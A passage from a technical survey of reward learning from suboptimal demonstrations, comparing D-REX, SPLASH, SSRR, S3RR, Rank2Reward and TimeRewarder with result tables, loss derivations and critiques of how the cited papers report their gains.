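Comparing these scores with the T-REX results from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much a true ranking helps. T-REX scored higher in Breakout, Enduro, Pong and Q*bert, although its demonstrations were worse on average in all seven games. D-REX scored higher in Beam Rider, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the demonstrations differed and both sets of scores are the best of three runs. The D-REX experiments also left out Hero, in which T-REX scored zero.

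Brown and colleagues also recorded the worst score in each set of Atari trials. The table shows these next to the best demonstration:

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX, worst | Demonstrator, worst | GAIL, worst | Cloning, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 2,916 | 900 | 352 | 528 |
| Breakout | 59 | 62 | 17 | 0 | 13 |
| Enduro | 134 | 152 | 37 | 13 | 35 |
| Pong | 14 | −21 | −5 | −14 | −2 |
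| Q*bert | 850 | 7,675 | 575 | 350 | 650 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 800 | 320 | 260 | 280 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 575 | 190 | 235 | 120 |

D-REX's worst score was higher than the demonstrator's worst score in every game except Pong, where it lost at least one match 21–0. In five of the seven games, even its worst trial beat the best demonstration. That is stronger evidence of improvement than a higher average, though the scores come from only the best of the three policies trained for each game.

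Brown and colleagues call these policies safer than the demonstrator, but the lowest score in 20 games is weak evidence about rare disasters. In Seaquest, D-REX scored almost exactly 800 every time, so something probably ended each game at about the same point. The submarine may have run out of air, since the reward network's input didn't include the oxygen meter.

A separate group, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), also reproduced the gains on robots in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, which used D-REX as a baseline for the group's own method, SSRR. D-REX's policies reached 149% of the average demonstration's return on HalfCheetah, 139% on Hopper and 189% on Ant, and beat the best demonstration on all three. These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers learned five rewards per robot and used the one that agreed best with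 the true reward.

### When noise gives the wrong ranking

D-REX needs a demonstrator who is clearly better than random. If a robot always drives into a wall, random steering will sometimes take it elsewhere, so the noisiest trajectories may be the best ones. D-REX would rank them last, and the learned reward would favor driving into the wall. Even a good demonstrator doesn't help if the behavior is so hard to clone that the cloned policy does no better than random.

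Ranking recordings of doing nothing last causes problems in tasks where inaction is the safest choice. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this for "extremely risky scenarios" and leave such tasks to future work. For example, a robot holding a tray of full glasses in a crowd may do best to stand still until people have passed, but this ranking would teach it to push through.

Systematic mistakes are a more common problem, and a ranking based on noise can't separate them from what the demonstrator wants. Suppose the person in the kitchen swings the robot's arm wide around the fruit bowl every time, out of habit. The clone copies the wide swing, and random actions disrupt it, so it becomes rarer as noise rises. D-REX treats features that become rarer with noise as rewarded, so it will tend to learn that a wide swing is good, and the new policy may swing even wider than the person did. A human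 ranking could correct this if some of the attempts took the direct path.

D-REX is therefore best at removing occasional mistakes and at extending the improvement from random actions to the demonstrator's behavior. It works well on the simulated robots because a robot acting randomly barely moves forward, the demonstrator moves slowly, and the goal is to move fast. But the network may also learn to reproduce the noise ranking from features that have little to do with the task. Random motor commands make a robot jerk, so the network could rank the trajectories correctly by rewarding only smooth motion, and a robot that stood still would then score well.

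Pan and colleagues look for systematic mistakes by comparing several demonstrators. They model each person's behavior as a mixture of the same two policies, one optimal and one suboptimal, in proportions that vary from person to person. The suboptimal policy doesn't have to be random, so the method can identify a detour that less skilled people take more often. It needs at least one answer from an expert to determine which policy is the good one. If everyone takes the detour equally often, comparing people reveals no more than adding noise does.

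### SPLASH and capture-the-flag

In 2025, Crowley and colleagues proposed SPLASH, which adapts D-REX to long games against an opponent. They tested it on a simulated game of capture-the-flag between two teams of two boats. A team scores by bringing the other team's flag home, and a boat tagged in enemy territory must return to its base before it can continue playing.

SPLASH's first change to D-REX is to clone a person's choices of behavior instead of low-level steering commands. The person controlled each boat by choosing among seven ready-made behaviors (attack, flank, avoid, retreat, guard, tag and do nothing) and won 47 of 50 games against a scripted opponent. A policy cloned from these choices won 99 of 100 games, with an average lead of 1.89 captures. When Crowley and colleagues cloned the steering commands from the same games, the policy won only 2 of 100 and trailed by an average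 of 1.86. Ordinary D-REX would have started from this second policy, which played so poorly that noise could hardly make it worse. In SPLASH, noise replaces the choice of behavior instead of the steering command.

The second change is to the comparisons, because the T-REX rule about starting times can mislead the network when a team loses. Suppose a team loses two games, one at a noise level of 0.7 and one at 0.9. The rule allows the program to compare the end of the first game, when the team is far behind, with the start of the second, when the score is 0–0. The first game is ranked higher because it has less noise, so the network learns that being far behind is better than being level. The same problem may have contributed to D-REX's failure in Pong, where the opponent can also score, though Brown and colleagues didn't test this.

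SPLASH avoids such comparisons with the whole games and score-based filter described earlier. It keeps one time step in 40, which reduces a full game of 750 seconds to about 190 states. A further term in the loss compares the start of a game with its end. For a win, this term is:

−log { exp(R(end)) / [exp(R(start)) + exp(R(end))] }

Here R(start) and R(end) are the learned rewards of the first and last states. For a won game, the term shrinks as the reward at the end rises above the reward at the start. For a loss, SPLASH reverses the sign, which pushes the reward at the end below the reward at the start. The reversed term has no lower limit, so the network can keep reducing it by giving the end of a lost game an ever lower reward. Two other terms penalize sudden changes in reward from one sampled state to the next, because the network doesn't receive the states in between.

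To test extrapolation, Crowley and colleagues trained the reward only on games with noise levels of 0.5, 0.67, 0.83 and 1, with 100 games at each, and discarded games that the team won by more than two captures. They then tested the reward on less noisy games. D-REX used the same clone, noise levels and number of training pairs (256,000). In their plots, SPLASH's predicted returns were much closer than D-REX's to the true returns at every level of performance. During a game, SPLASH's reward rose when the team scored and fell when the opponent did, while D-REX's fluctuated without clearly following either.

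Testing SPLASH against D-REX doesn't isolate the effect of better comparisons, because only SPLASH had access to the score and winner of each game. Removing the filter, the start-and-end term or the smoothing made SPLASH's reward noisier, so each seems to help, but these results appear only as plots from the simulator.

The experiments also don't show that SPLASH can beat its demonstrator. Crowley and colleagues don't report training any policy on the SPLASH reward, and the less noisy test games came from the clone. Some of those games had higher scores than the human games, but the human games ended when a team reached two captures, while the test games allowed ten. The 99 wins in 100 games also came from the clone, not from a policy trained on the SPLASH reward.

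## Measurements of how performance falls as noise rises

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels, not how much worse the policy gets from one level to the next. That amount varies by task, since a little noise ruins a policy in some tasks and barely affects it in others. Chen and colleagues measured how performance falls across the full range of noise levels and used the result to design SSRR (Self-Supervised Reward Regression).

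### The shape of the decline

They trained agents to convergence on the true reward in five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks, using three reinforcement-learning algorithms. They then replaced a growing share of each agent's actions with random ones and recorded the true return. The decline followed a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, with four parameters:

σ(ε) = c / [1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))] + y₀

Here ε is the noise level, c is the height of the drop, x₀ is the noise level at its midpoint, k is its steepness, and y₀ is a vertical offset. With c = 100, x₀ = 0.3, k = −10 and y₀ = 0, the return is 95 without noise, 50 at a noise level of 0.3, 12 at 0.5 and almost 0 at 1. Most of the drop occurs in the first half of the noise range.

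The sigmoid had an average R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit. Chen and colleagues attribute a different relation to D-REX, apparently a straight line across evenly spaced noise levels. Its R² averaged 0.812 and varied much more between tasks.

Part of this gap arises because a sigmoid can be stretched until it is almost straight, so it should never fit much worse than a line. The Atari tests used only five noise levels, and a sigmoid with four parameters can closely fit five steadily falling points whatever the true shape. The MuJoCo curves are better evidence because they have 20 noise levels each.

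The agents were also far better than the policies that D-REX and SSRR add noise to, so their performance had further to fall. A clone of a weak demonstrator may already be close to random play. The earlier measurements by Brown and colleagues used such clones, but they support only the ranking of policies by noise level, not any particular curve for how performance falls.

### Does a ranking loss ignore the amount of noise?

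Chen and colleagues also proved a theorem about the D-REX loss. Take three trajectories in order of increasing noise, with learned returns r₁, r₂ and r₃, and hold r₁ and r₃ fixed. Two of the three comparisons involve r₂, so the part of the loss that depends on it is:

log[1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)] + log[1 + exp(r₃ − r₂)]

The first term grows as r₂ rises toward r₁, and the second grows as r₂ falls toward r₃. Their slopes cancel when r₂ − r₁ = r₃ − r₂, which gives:

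r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2

This result doesn't depend on the noise levels. If r₁ is 10 and r₃ is 0, the loss is lowest with r₂ at 5, whether the noise levels are 0%, 50% and 100% or 0%, 1% and 100%. A policy that acts at random once in a hundred steps will usually do almost as well as one that never does, so a return of 5 is much too low in the second case.

The exact midpoint result is specific to three trajectories. With four trajectories and the outer returns fixed at 6 and 0, minimizing the loss gives middle returns of about 4.06 and 1.94. The spacing is still nearly even, so the objection still holds.

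A more serious limitation is that the theorem treats the returns as if they could be chosen independently. A reward network assigns rewards to states, and each return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Suppose a good step is worth w and a bad step is worth 0. A clean trajectory has 1,000 good steps, one with 1% noise has 990, and a random one has none. Their returns are 1,000w, 990w and 0, so the middle return is 99% of the way from the lowest to the highest for every positive w. The loss would be lower if it were halfway, but no reward of this form can achieve that. A large network has more freedom because it can pick out oddities of individual trajectories, but this gets harder when the same reward has to fit many trajectories at each noise level.

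The extreme example doesn't arise in D-REX in practice either, because its noise levels are almost evenly spaced. On robots, D-REX also skips pairs with similar noise levels, so it would compare the 0% and 1% trajectories only with the random one, and the loss wouldn't penalize scoring those two the same.

The theorem does reflect a real limitation of rankings, which don't show how much better one demonstration is than another. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to learn the strength of each preference as well as its direction. On HalfCheetah, policies trained on its reward had an average final return of 5,345, against 5,084 with the Bradley–Terry loss, a difference well within the spread between runs. SSRR instead tries to use noise levels to estimate these differences in quality.

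### From a curve to a reward

SSRR has three phases:

1. **Generate data.** Run AIRL on the demonstrations to get a policy and an initial reward. Add different amounts of noise to the policy, and score each resulting trajectory with the initial reward.
2. **Fit the curve.** Fit a sigmoid to these scores as a function of noise. This smooths out erratic scores from the initial reward.
3. **Learn the final reward and policy.** Train a new reward network to match the curve, then train a policy on its output.

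The loss in the third phase is:

L = average over trajectories of [Σ R(s, a) − σ(ε)]²

With the example curve above, every trajectory at a noise level of 0.5 has a target return of 12, whatever score the initial reward gave it. Training on these targets fixes the scale of the reward, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not do. SSRR also trains on snippets, with targets proportional to their length, so a 100-step snippet from a 1,000-step trajectory has a target of 1.2. This assumes that the robot accumulates reward at a steady rate, which is reasonable for running but not for a task that gives reward only at the end.

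The initial reward has a weakness of its own. AIRL trains it to distinguish the demonstrations from the current policy's behavior, so it may be unreliable in the unfamiliar states that noise leads to. Chen and colleagues' remedy, Noisy-AIRL, adds noise to the policy during AIRL training. If D(s, a) is the classifier's probability that a step came from a demonstration, the classifier minimizes:

L = −E_demo[log D(s, a)] − E_noisy[(π(a|s) / π_ε(a|s)) · log(1 − D(s, a))]

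The first average runs over the demonstrations and the second over the noisy policy π_ε. The ratio reduces the weight of actions that the policy π would rarely choose without noise, while the classifier is still trained on the unusual states. In the simulations, about half the trajectories in each training round had no noise, and the rest had noise levels of at most 0.25. SSRR then uses the resulting reward to score trajectories with noise levels up to 1, so most of the curve lies outside the range that Noisy-AIRL covers.

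### Better data or a better loss?

Chen and colleagues tested SSRR on three simulated robots, with demonstrations from partly trained agents. They gave SSRR and D-REX the same noisy trajectories, which came from a behavioral clone (as in the original D-REX), plain AIRL or Noisy-AIRL. The table shows the average correlation between learned and true returns over five datasets.

| Robot | Source of noisy trajectories | SSRR | D-REX |
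|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Clone | 0.883 | 0.845 |
| HalfCheetah | AIRL | 0.917 | 0.895 |
| HalfCheetah | Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 | 0.860 |
| Hopper | Clone | −0.050 | −0.023 |
| Hopper | AIRL | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| Hopper | Noisy-AIRL | 0.940 | 0.880 |
| Ant | Clone | 0.649 | 0.621 |
| Ant | AIRL | 0.615 | 0.335 |
| Ant | Noisy-AIRL | 0.970 | 0.199 |

The full SSRR method, with Noisy-AIRL, reached 0.94, 0.94 and 0.97. For Hopper, the paper reports two D-REX figures, 0.797 in its introduction, using AIRL data, and −0.023 in its results section, using data from the clone, as the original D-REX does. The lower figure doesn't show that the ranking loss failed, because SSRR did just as badly on the same data.

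On HalfCheetah and Hopper, SSRR and D-REX differed by less than 0.04 with either clone or AIRL data, so most of the gain on Hopper came from better trajectories rather than from the noise-performance curve. On Ant, however, SSRR reached 0.970 with Noisy-AIRL data and D-REX reached only 0.199, much lower than its result with clone data.

For these tests, Chen and colleagues let Hopper and Ant episodes continue after the robot falls. They note that a constant reward of 1 per step would otherwise correlate almost perfectly with the true return, because robots that stay up longer collect more. The change makes the test harder to pass by accident, but it also means their Hopper task differs from the one in the D-REX experiments.

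The policies show larger differences than the correlations:

| Robot | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | SSRR | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,085 | 2,853 | 1,619 |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,253 | 3,298 | 1,574 |
| Ant | 1,157 | 1,202 | 3,944 | 2,185 |

SSRR scored at least 2.6 times as high as the best demonstration on every robot. The introduction reports gains over the average demonstration of 163%, 192% and 141% for SSRR, and 49%, 89% and 39% for D-REX. The returns in the table imply 241% rather than 141% for SSRR on Ant, and they swap D-REX's figures for Hopper and Ant. The 241% figure also matches the paper's stated average of 199%, so these look like errors in the introduction. Each policy used whichever of five learned rewards agreed best with the true reward.

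### Can weak demonstrations calibrate the curve?

SSRR estimates how fast performance falls as noise rises, but it measures performance with a reward that AIRL learns from the same weak demonstrations SSRR is meant to surpass. AIRL gives high reward to behavior that resembles the demonstrator's. If AIRL succeeds, the fitted curve may show how quickly noise makes the policy stop resembling the demonstrator, which may differ from how quickly its true return falls.

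In *Aux-AIRL*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this step on HalfCheetah and Hopper. They trained the initial reward and policy once, generated one set of noisy trajectories, and changed only the curve. Each result is the average of three runs, with its standard error.

| Fitted curve | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (SSRR) | 1,149 ± 945 | 1,917 ± 102 |
| Linear | 821 ± 209 | 2,447 ± 199 |
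| Quadratic | 775 ± 419 | 1,630 ± 340 |
| Exponential | 476 ± 881 | 2,529 ± 315 |

The sigmoid had no consistent advantage, and on Hopper a straight line and an exponential both did better. The SSRR results were well below the published 2,853 and 3,298, partly because Cui and colleagues averaged their runs instead of choosing one by its agreement with the true reward. They object that selecting a run this way is impractical when the true reward is unknown. It is also unreliable, since one HalfCheetah run had a correlation of 0.969 with the true reward but a return of −699.

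They then skipped the fitting on HalfCheetah and used four curves chosen by hand, all of which did better than any fitted curve. The best was the straight line 1 − ε, with an average return of 4,947. This is the same evenly spaced relation that Chen and colleagues criticized in D-REX.

The hand-picked curves all run from 1 down to about 0, while the fitted curves take their scale from the AIRL reward. The scale of the reward affects the result because the policy's training objective includes a bonus for randomness, so some of the improvement may come from scale rather than shape. Either way, calibrating the curve against the initial reward didn't help.

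SSRR performed much worse when the noise levels were removed and the final reward had to match the AIRL scores directly. HalfCheetah's returns were negative in all three runs, and Hopper's were around 1,020, below the average demonstration. Cui and colleagues conclude that SSRR works mainly because it forces the reward to be lower for noisier behavior. Their own method adds that requirement to AIRL's training as an extra loss term. It reached 2,192 on HalfCheetah and 1,454 on Hopper, compared with 1,873 and 1,189 for plain AIRL.

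On HalfCheetah, plain AIRL beats the demonstration by 73% and exceeds the average of the SSRR reruns, yet Chen and colleagues did not include AIRL as a baseline when they compared policies. Cui and colleagues' study undercuts the claim that an accurate curve is what matters. However, they describe it as ongoing work, and both tasks reward running faster, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of task.

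### Making policies worse without random actions

The SSRR group soon questioned random noise in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021), pointing out that a random action does little harm while a robot is idle but can do a lot in the middle of a maneuver. Random behavior is also not the worst possible. A simulated cheetah that moves at random stays roughly where it is and scores higher than one that runs backward, which noise will rarely produce.

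S3RR (Systematic Self-Supervised Reward Regression) keeps SSRR's second and third phases but trains a separate AIRL policy for each level of quality. It was tested with three ways of making the policies progressively worse: giving AIRL fewer demonstrations (from ten down to one), using networks with fewer layers (from five down to one), and penalizing large weights in the policy network more strongly.

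| Method | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah return | Ant correlation | Ant return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| Weight penalty | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| SSRR with Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |

On HalfCheetah, the best demonstration scored 1,246, so the weight penalty led to a policy that scored more than six times as high. The policy's return was about 2.8 times SSRR's. The paper describes it as 415% better, but that figure is the difference in percentage points between two ratios. The SSRR results also came from a different set of demonstrations.

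On Ant, all three variants scored below the demonstrations' average return of 1,298. Their returns were within 12 points of each other, so the robot may have learned the same poor behavior each time, perhaps standing still.

These alternatives also rely on an assumption about order, which can fail. Chen and colleagues found that AIRL performed well with penalties of 1 and 100 but acted at random with a penalty of 10, apparently on Ant. S3RR would have treated the policy with a penalty of 100 as the worst of the set. Training a new policy for every level also takes much more computation than adding noise to one.

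### Demonstrations that include failures

*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) tested D-REX and SSRR on mixtures of demonstrations ranging from worse than random to near-optimal. On Ant, where a fifth of the demonstrations came from a fully trained policy, D-REX had an average return of −2,468 and SSRR −105, while plain AIRL reached 3,016. SSRR starts from AIRL, so its later phases seem to have ruined a good policy. In a simulated task where a robot arm moves a bottle around an obstacle, AIRL succeeded in 87% of trials, while D-REX and SSRR never succeeded.

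Zhang and colleagues blame the poor results of D-REX and SSRR on incorrect rankings, since adding noise to a failed attempt doesn't necessarily make it worse. This is plausible, but T-REX had correct rankings for 5% of the trajectories and also failed, scoring −1,868 on Ant and never succeeding with the arm. When they ranked all 200 trajectories on Reacher, T-REX improved from about −82 to −27, roughly level with AIRL. So T-REX did poorly partly because it had few rankings, and something besides bad rankings may have hurt D-REX and SSRR. The mixtures also contained excellent demonstrations, which favors imitation methods.

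### Later uses and replacements of the noise assumption

Researchers have since used noise rankings outside games and robotics. In *Explore 3D Dance Generation via Reward Model from Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) cloned human dancers' movements to music, added random poses and ranked the resulting dances by noise. They report that performance tends to fall as noise rises. But random poses easily spoil a dance, so this result doesn't show that the learned reward scores a better dance above a good one.

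*PROF* (2025) assumes only that an expert trajectory is better than a noisy copy of it, which is weaker than assuming that performance falls steadily across many noise levels. It uses a language model to write candidate reward functions as code, then evaluates them partly by checking whether they score expert trajectories higher than copies with noise added to the recorded observations and actions. The copies never ran in the environment, so they can contain sequences of states that could not occur there.

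Random noise is a poor model of human mistakes. *AWLS* (2026) builds mixed-quality robot data with noise that changes smoothly from step to step, but describes even this noise as an imperfect model of people, who hesitate, pause, grasp an object twice or take indirect paths.

Two other methods try to infer differences in quality instead of creating them with random actions. *Good Better Best* (2023) simulates a loss of expertise with a diffusion process, which corrupts data gradually, and compares two policies by predicting how many steps of corruption separate them. Pan and colleagues infer skill from differences between demonstrators. They report that even when every demonstrator followed the optimal policy only 5% to 15% of the time, their learned policy did about as well as methods trained on just the optimal part of the data. Because the data contained optimal behavior, their method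 had to find that behavior rather than extrapolate beyond it.

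## Rankings taken from time order

Every recording shows the order in which things happened, so nobody has to supply it. Researchers have used this order in two ways. One compares a learner's whole attempts and assumes that later ones are better. The other compares moments within a single attempt and assumes that later ones are closer to the goal. If a person practices loading the dishwasher for a week, comparing attempts can work even if every attempt is clumsy. Comparing moments needs only one recording, but the recording has to end well.

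### Later attempts by a learner

Brown and colleagues tested the first idea with the walking robots from the original T-REX experiments. They used the same demonstrations, but ranked them by when PPO produced them instead of by true return. The table shows the distance traveled, with the standard deviation over 25 trials.

| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, time order |
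|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 ± 1.9 | 51.4 ± 4.5 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 ± 11.0 | 54.9 ± 2.3 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 ± 3.8 | 154.7 ± 57.4 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 ± 3.2 | 10.7 ± 3.8 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 ± 1.7 | 11.4 ± 0.6 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 ± 0.4 | 11.2 ± 0.6 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 ± 2.9 | 5.6 ± 5.9 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 ± 2.5 | 1.3 ± 0.3 |

With time order, T-REX traveled farther than the best demonstration in seven of the eight sets, the same seven as with the true ranking. It did better than with the true ranking in four sets and worse in the other four. Its lead on HalfCheetah in stage 3 is probably due to chance, since it is small next to a standard deviation of 57.4. On Ant in stage 2, the robot barely moved, although one demonstration had traveled 54.6. T-REX also failed to beat the best demonstration there with the true ranking, but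 it did worse with time order.

Brown and colleagues write that the time-ordered policies beat BCO and GAIL everywhere except on Ant in stage 2. Their results show another exception on Hopper in stage 3, where GAIL reached 12.6 and time-ordered T-REX reached 11.2.

The experiment is also easier than learning from a person who is practicing. PPO tends to improve fairly steadily when it trains on the true reward, while people get tired, switch to a better technique that goes badly at first, or keep changing their style after they have stopped improving. The experiment still used the true return to choose which demonstrations went into each set.

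### Inferring a reward from how a learner changes

T-REX uses only the order of the attempts. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, also assume that the observed agent improves, but they use the way its policy changes as well. They model the agent as maximizing its return plus a bonus for acting randomly. In Jacq and colleagues' model, each update makes the policy favor actions that did well under the previous policy:

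π_new(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/α)

The sum runs over all actions b. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, and α sets how much randomness the agent keeps. Taking logarithms for any two actions gives:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = α log [π_new(a | s) / π_new(b | s)]

Suppose that after an update, the kitchen robot takes the direct path past the fruit bowl 73% of the time and the wide path 27%. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so the direct path must be worth about α more to the robot than the wide one. An observer who knows the old and new policies can infer a reward from such differences, up to adjustments that don't change which policy is best.

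This approach can also learn from mistakes that an expert never makes. For example, a learner who breaks several plates and gradually stops provides direct evidence about how bad breaking a plate is. Jacq and colleagues observed agents that used various reinforcement-learning algorithms on tasks with discrete and continuous states and actions. They report that an observer trained on the recovered reward can outperform the agent it watched. The agents were programs, whose learning rules are much easier to model than a person's.

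*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes an observer who sees the parameters of a learner's successive policies and trajectories from each, and looks for a reward that explains every update. If the learner follows the gradient of its expected return, each update moves the policy toward behavior that its reward favors. When the learner is a person rather than a program, there are no parameters to log, so the observer would have to estimate a policy from each stage of practice.

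One version of the model in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes a no-regret learner, which doesn't have to improve with every attempt. Regret is the learner's total shortfall compared with the best fixed policy, and "no regret" means that the average shortfall per step shrinks toward zero. For example, if total regret is 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000 steps, the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The learner can still make an occasional terrible attempt late in training, which a ranking by time would put near the top. However, a no-regret learner eventually performs almost as well as the best fixed policy on average, so an observer has the most room to outperform it early on, when there is the least evidence about its reward.

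### From later frames to a progress score

Comparing moments within a demonstration requires a score u(s) that rises from one frame to the next. For two frames i and j of the same video, where j comes later, the Bradley–Terry model gives:

P(frame j ranks above frame i) = exp(u(s_j)) / [exp(u(s_i)) + exp(u(s_j))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(u(s_j)) turns this into 1 / [1 + exp(u(s_i) − u(s_j))]. The frame-ranking loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over all pairs of frames:

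L = Σ log [1 + exp(u(s_i) − u(s_j))]

This is the T-REX loss applied to pairs of single frames from the same trajectory. A 100-frame video provides 4,950 pairs without human labels. But none of these pairs compares a good attempt with a bad one, so the network learns only what changes during an attempt. T-REX's start-time rule on Atari relies on a weaker form of the same assumption, that later frames are better.

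A network can learn the amount of progress instead of the order of frames. The simplest target for frame t of a video with T frames is t/T, so a frame halfway through has a score of 0.5. This gives the score a fixed scale, but assumes that the demonstrator makes progress at a constant rate.

### Paying for position or for progress

Using a progress score directly as a reward can fail. Suppose a robot moves along a row of five states, numbered 0 to 4, with progress scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It starts in state 0 and can move to a neighboring state or stay put at each step. The episode ends when the robot enters state 4, the goal, or after 20 steps. The reward after each step could be either the score of the robot's current state or the change in score during that step.

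| Behavior | Pay the score | Pay the change |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 2.5 | 1 |
| Go to state 3 and wait until time runs out | 14.25 | 0.75 |
| Go to state 3, wait, and enter the goal on step 20 | 14.5 | 1 |
| Go to state 3, back to state 1, then to the goal | 4.5 | 1 |

If the agent receives the score as its reward at each step, going straight to the goal is the worst of the four behaviors, because reaching the goal ends the rewards. Waiting beside the goal earns 0.75 per step until the episode ends.

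Paying the change removes this incentive because the intermediate scores cancel:

[p(s₁) − p(s₀)] + [p(s₂) − p(s₁)] + … + [p(s_N) − p(s_{N−1})] = p(s_N) − p(s₀)

Without discounting, the total reward depends only on the first and last states. Every route to the goal earns 1, however long it takes, so the robot has no reason to wait or to hurry. Discounting gives it a reason to hurry. With γ at 0.9, going straight to the goal earns 0.86, while waiting and entering on step 20 earns 0.71.

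Changing how episodes end also changes the best behavior. If the episode continues after the robot reaches the goal and the robot can stay there, using the score as the reward gives the direct route a total of 18.5, more than waiting in state 3. Subtracting 1 from every score also makes the direct route better than waiting, because each step spent away from the goal then has a negative reward. The direct route totals −1.5, compared with −5.75 for waiting in state 3 until time runs out.

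In the same example, a policy trained on progress might beat its demonstrator. If the person always takes a wide path around the fruit bowl, a discounted reward for progress favors a shorter route to the same final state, so the robot could finish faster. Reaching a better final state is harder, because training gives the highest scores to the last frames of the demonstrations. If the person always leaves one plate on the table, those frames show a table with one plate left, and that is what gets scored as finished.

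### Staying close to the demonstrated states

A score fitted only to successful videos can be wrong in situations those videos don't show. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) illustrated this with a maze with two walls. After training on 20 demonstrations, the network gave high scores to places that no demonstration had visited, and always moving toward higher scores did not necessarily lead to the goal.

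Rank2Reward trains u with the frame-ranking loss, then sets the score of the starting state to 0. The probability that a state ranks above the start is then p(s) = 1/[1 + exp(−u(s))]. It trains the policy to maximize the average of log p(s), minus a penalty for visiting different states from the demonstrator. The penalty is α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[d_π(s)/d_demo(s)] over the states the policy visits, where d_π(s) and d_demo(s) are how often the policy and the demonstrator visit state s.

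Nobody knows these frequencies for camera images, so a classifier D estimates their ratio. Like GAIL's, it compares the demonstrations with the policy's own behavior, but it sees only frames. If it sees equal numbers of both, an ideal classifier outputs D = d_demo/(d_demo + d_π), which means that D/(1 − D) equals d_demo/d_π. Substituting this into the penalty gives the reward:

r(s) = log p(s) + α log [D(s) / (1 − D(s))]

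The classifier doesn't change the reward of a frame that it rates as equally likely to come from either source. If it gives a frame a 10% chance of coming from a demonstration, the reward drops by 2.2α. The first term, log p(s), is always negative, so it lowers the total reward a little at each step spent waiting near the goal. But the second term can be positive, and could outweigh this loss in states that look like the demonstrations.

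The penalty makes the reward harder to exploit but also limits extrapolation. A robot that finds a better route through new states loses reward for leaving the old ones. T-REX makes a different compromise and lets the policy go wherever the learned reward is high.

Yang and colleagues tested Rank2Reward on eight tasks in Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm handles objects on a table. They measured return under the benchmark's own reward, averaged over three training runs. Rank2Reward clearly outperformed GAIL, AIRL and other imitation methods at using a hammer, opening a drawer, pressing a button and assembling parts. ROT, which rewards a policy for matching demonstrated trajectories, did noticeably better than Rank2Reward at pushing an object and opening a door.

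They also trained a real robot arm on six tasks, using camera images and videos without recorded actions, and compared the results with GAIL:

| Task | Measure (lower is better) | Rank2Reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Final distance from goal, cm | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Pushing | Final distance from goal, cm | 0 | 1.26 |
| Pushing around an obstacle | Steps needed to learn the task | 4,391 | Failed |
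| Opening a drawer | Steps needed to learn the task | 6,079 | Failed |
| Sweeping | Objects left on the table | 0% | 60% |
| Drawing | Steps needed to learn the task | 79 | Failed |

The robot practiced each task for less than two hours. These are strong results for learning from video, but they don't show that the robot outperformed the person in the videos. Three of the measures are how long the robot took to learn, not how quickly it did the task afterward. Sweeping every object off the table is a perfect result, but a competent demonstrator would do the same.

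### Signed distances between frames

TimeRewarder, a method that Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, pays for change instead of position. Its network looks at two frames, u and v, from a video with T frames, and predicts the signed distance between them:

d = (v − u)/(T − 1)

In a video of 101 frames, the distance from frame 20 to frame 50 is 0.3, and the distance from frame 50 to frame 20 is −0.3. The backward pairs give the network examples of lost progress, even though every video shows a success. Training samples closer pairs more often, with probability proportional to 1 divided by the gap between the frames, because the reward depends on small changes. During reinforcement learning, the reward at each step is the predicted distance from the current image to the next.

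TimeRewarder's network scores each pair of images directly, so its predictions for a move and for the reverse move don't have to add up to zero. If the predictions were exact differences in a single progress score, they would cancel around any loop, but TimeRewarder only approximates this. A robot could in principle gain a little reward by repeatedly moving back and forth where the two predictions add up to more than zero.

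Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten Meta-World tasks, with 100 videos per task from the benchmark's scripted policies and eight training runs per method. The policies being trained also received a bonus whenever the simulator detected success. TimeRewarder reached nearly perfect success rates on nine tasks within 200,000 steps. On nine of the ten tasks, it learned fastest and had the highest final success rate, compared with Rank2Reward, two other progress-based rewards and three imitation methods.

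It also did better on nine tasks than policies trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hand-written reward gives little guidance before the robot touches an object. If so, the learned reward is easier to learn from, but it doesn't necessarily describe the goal more accurately.

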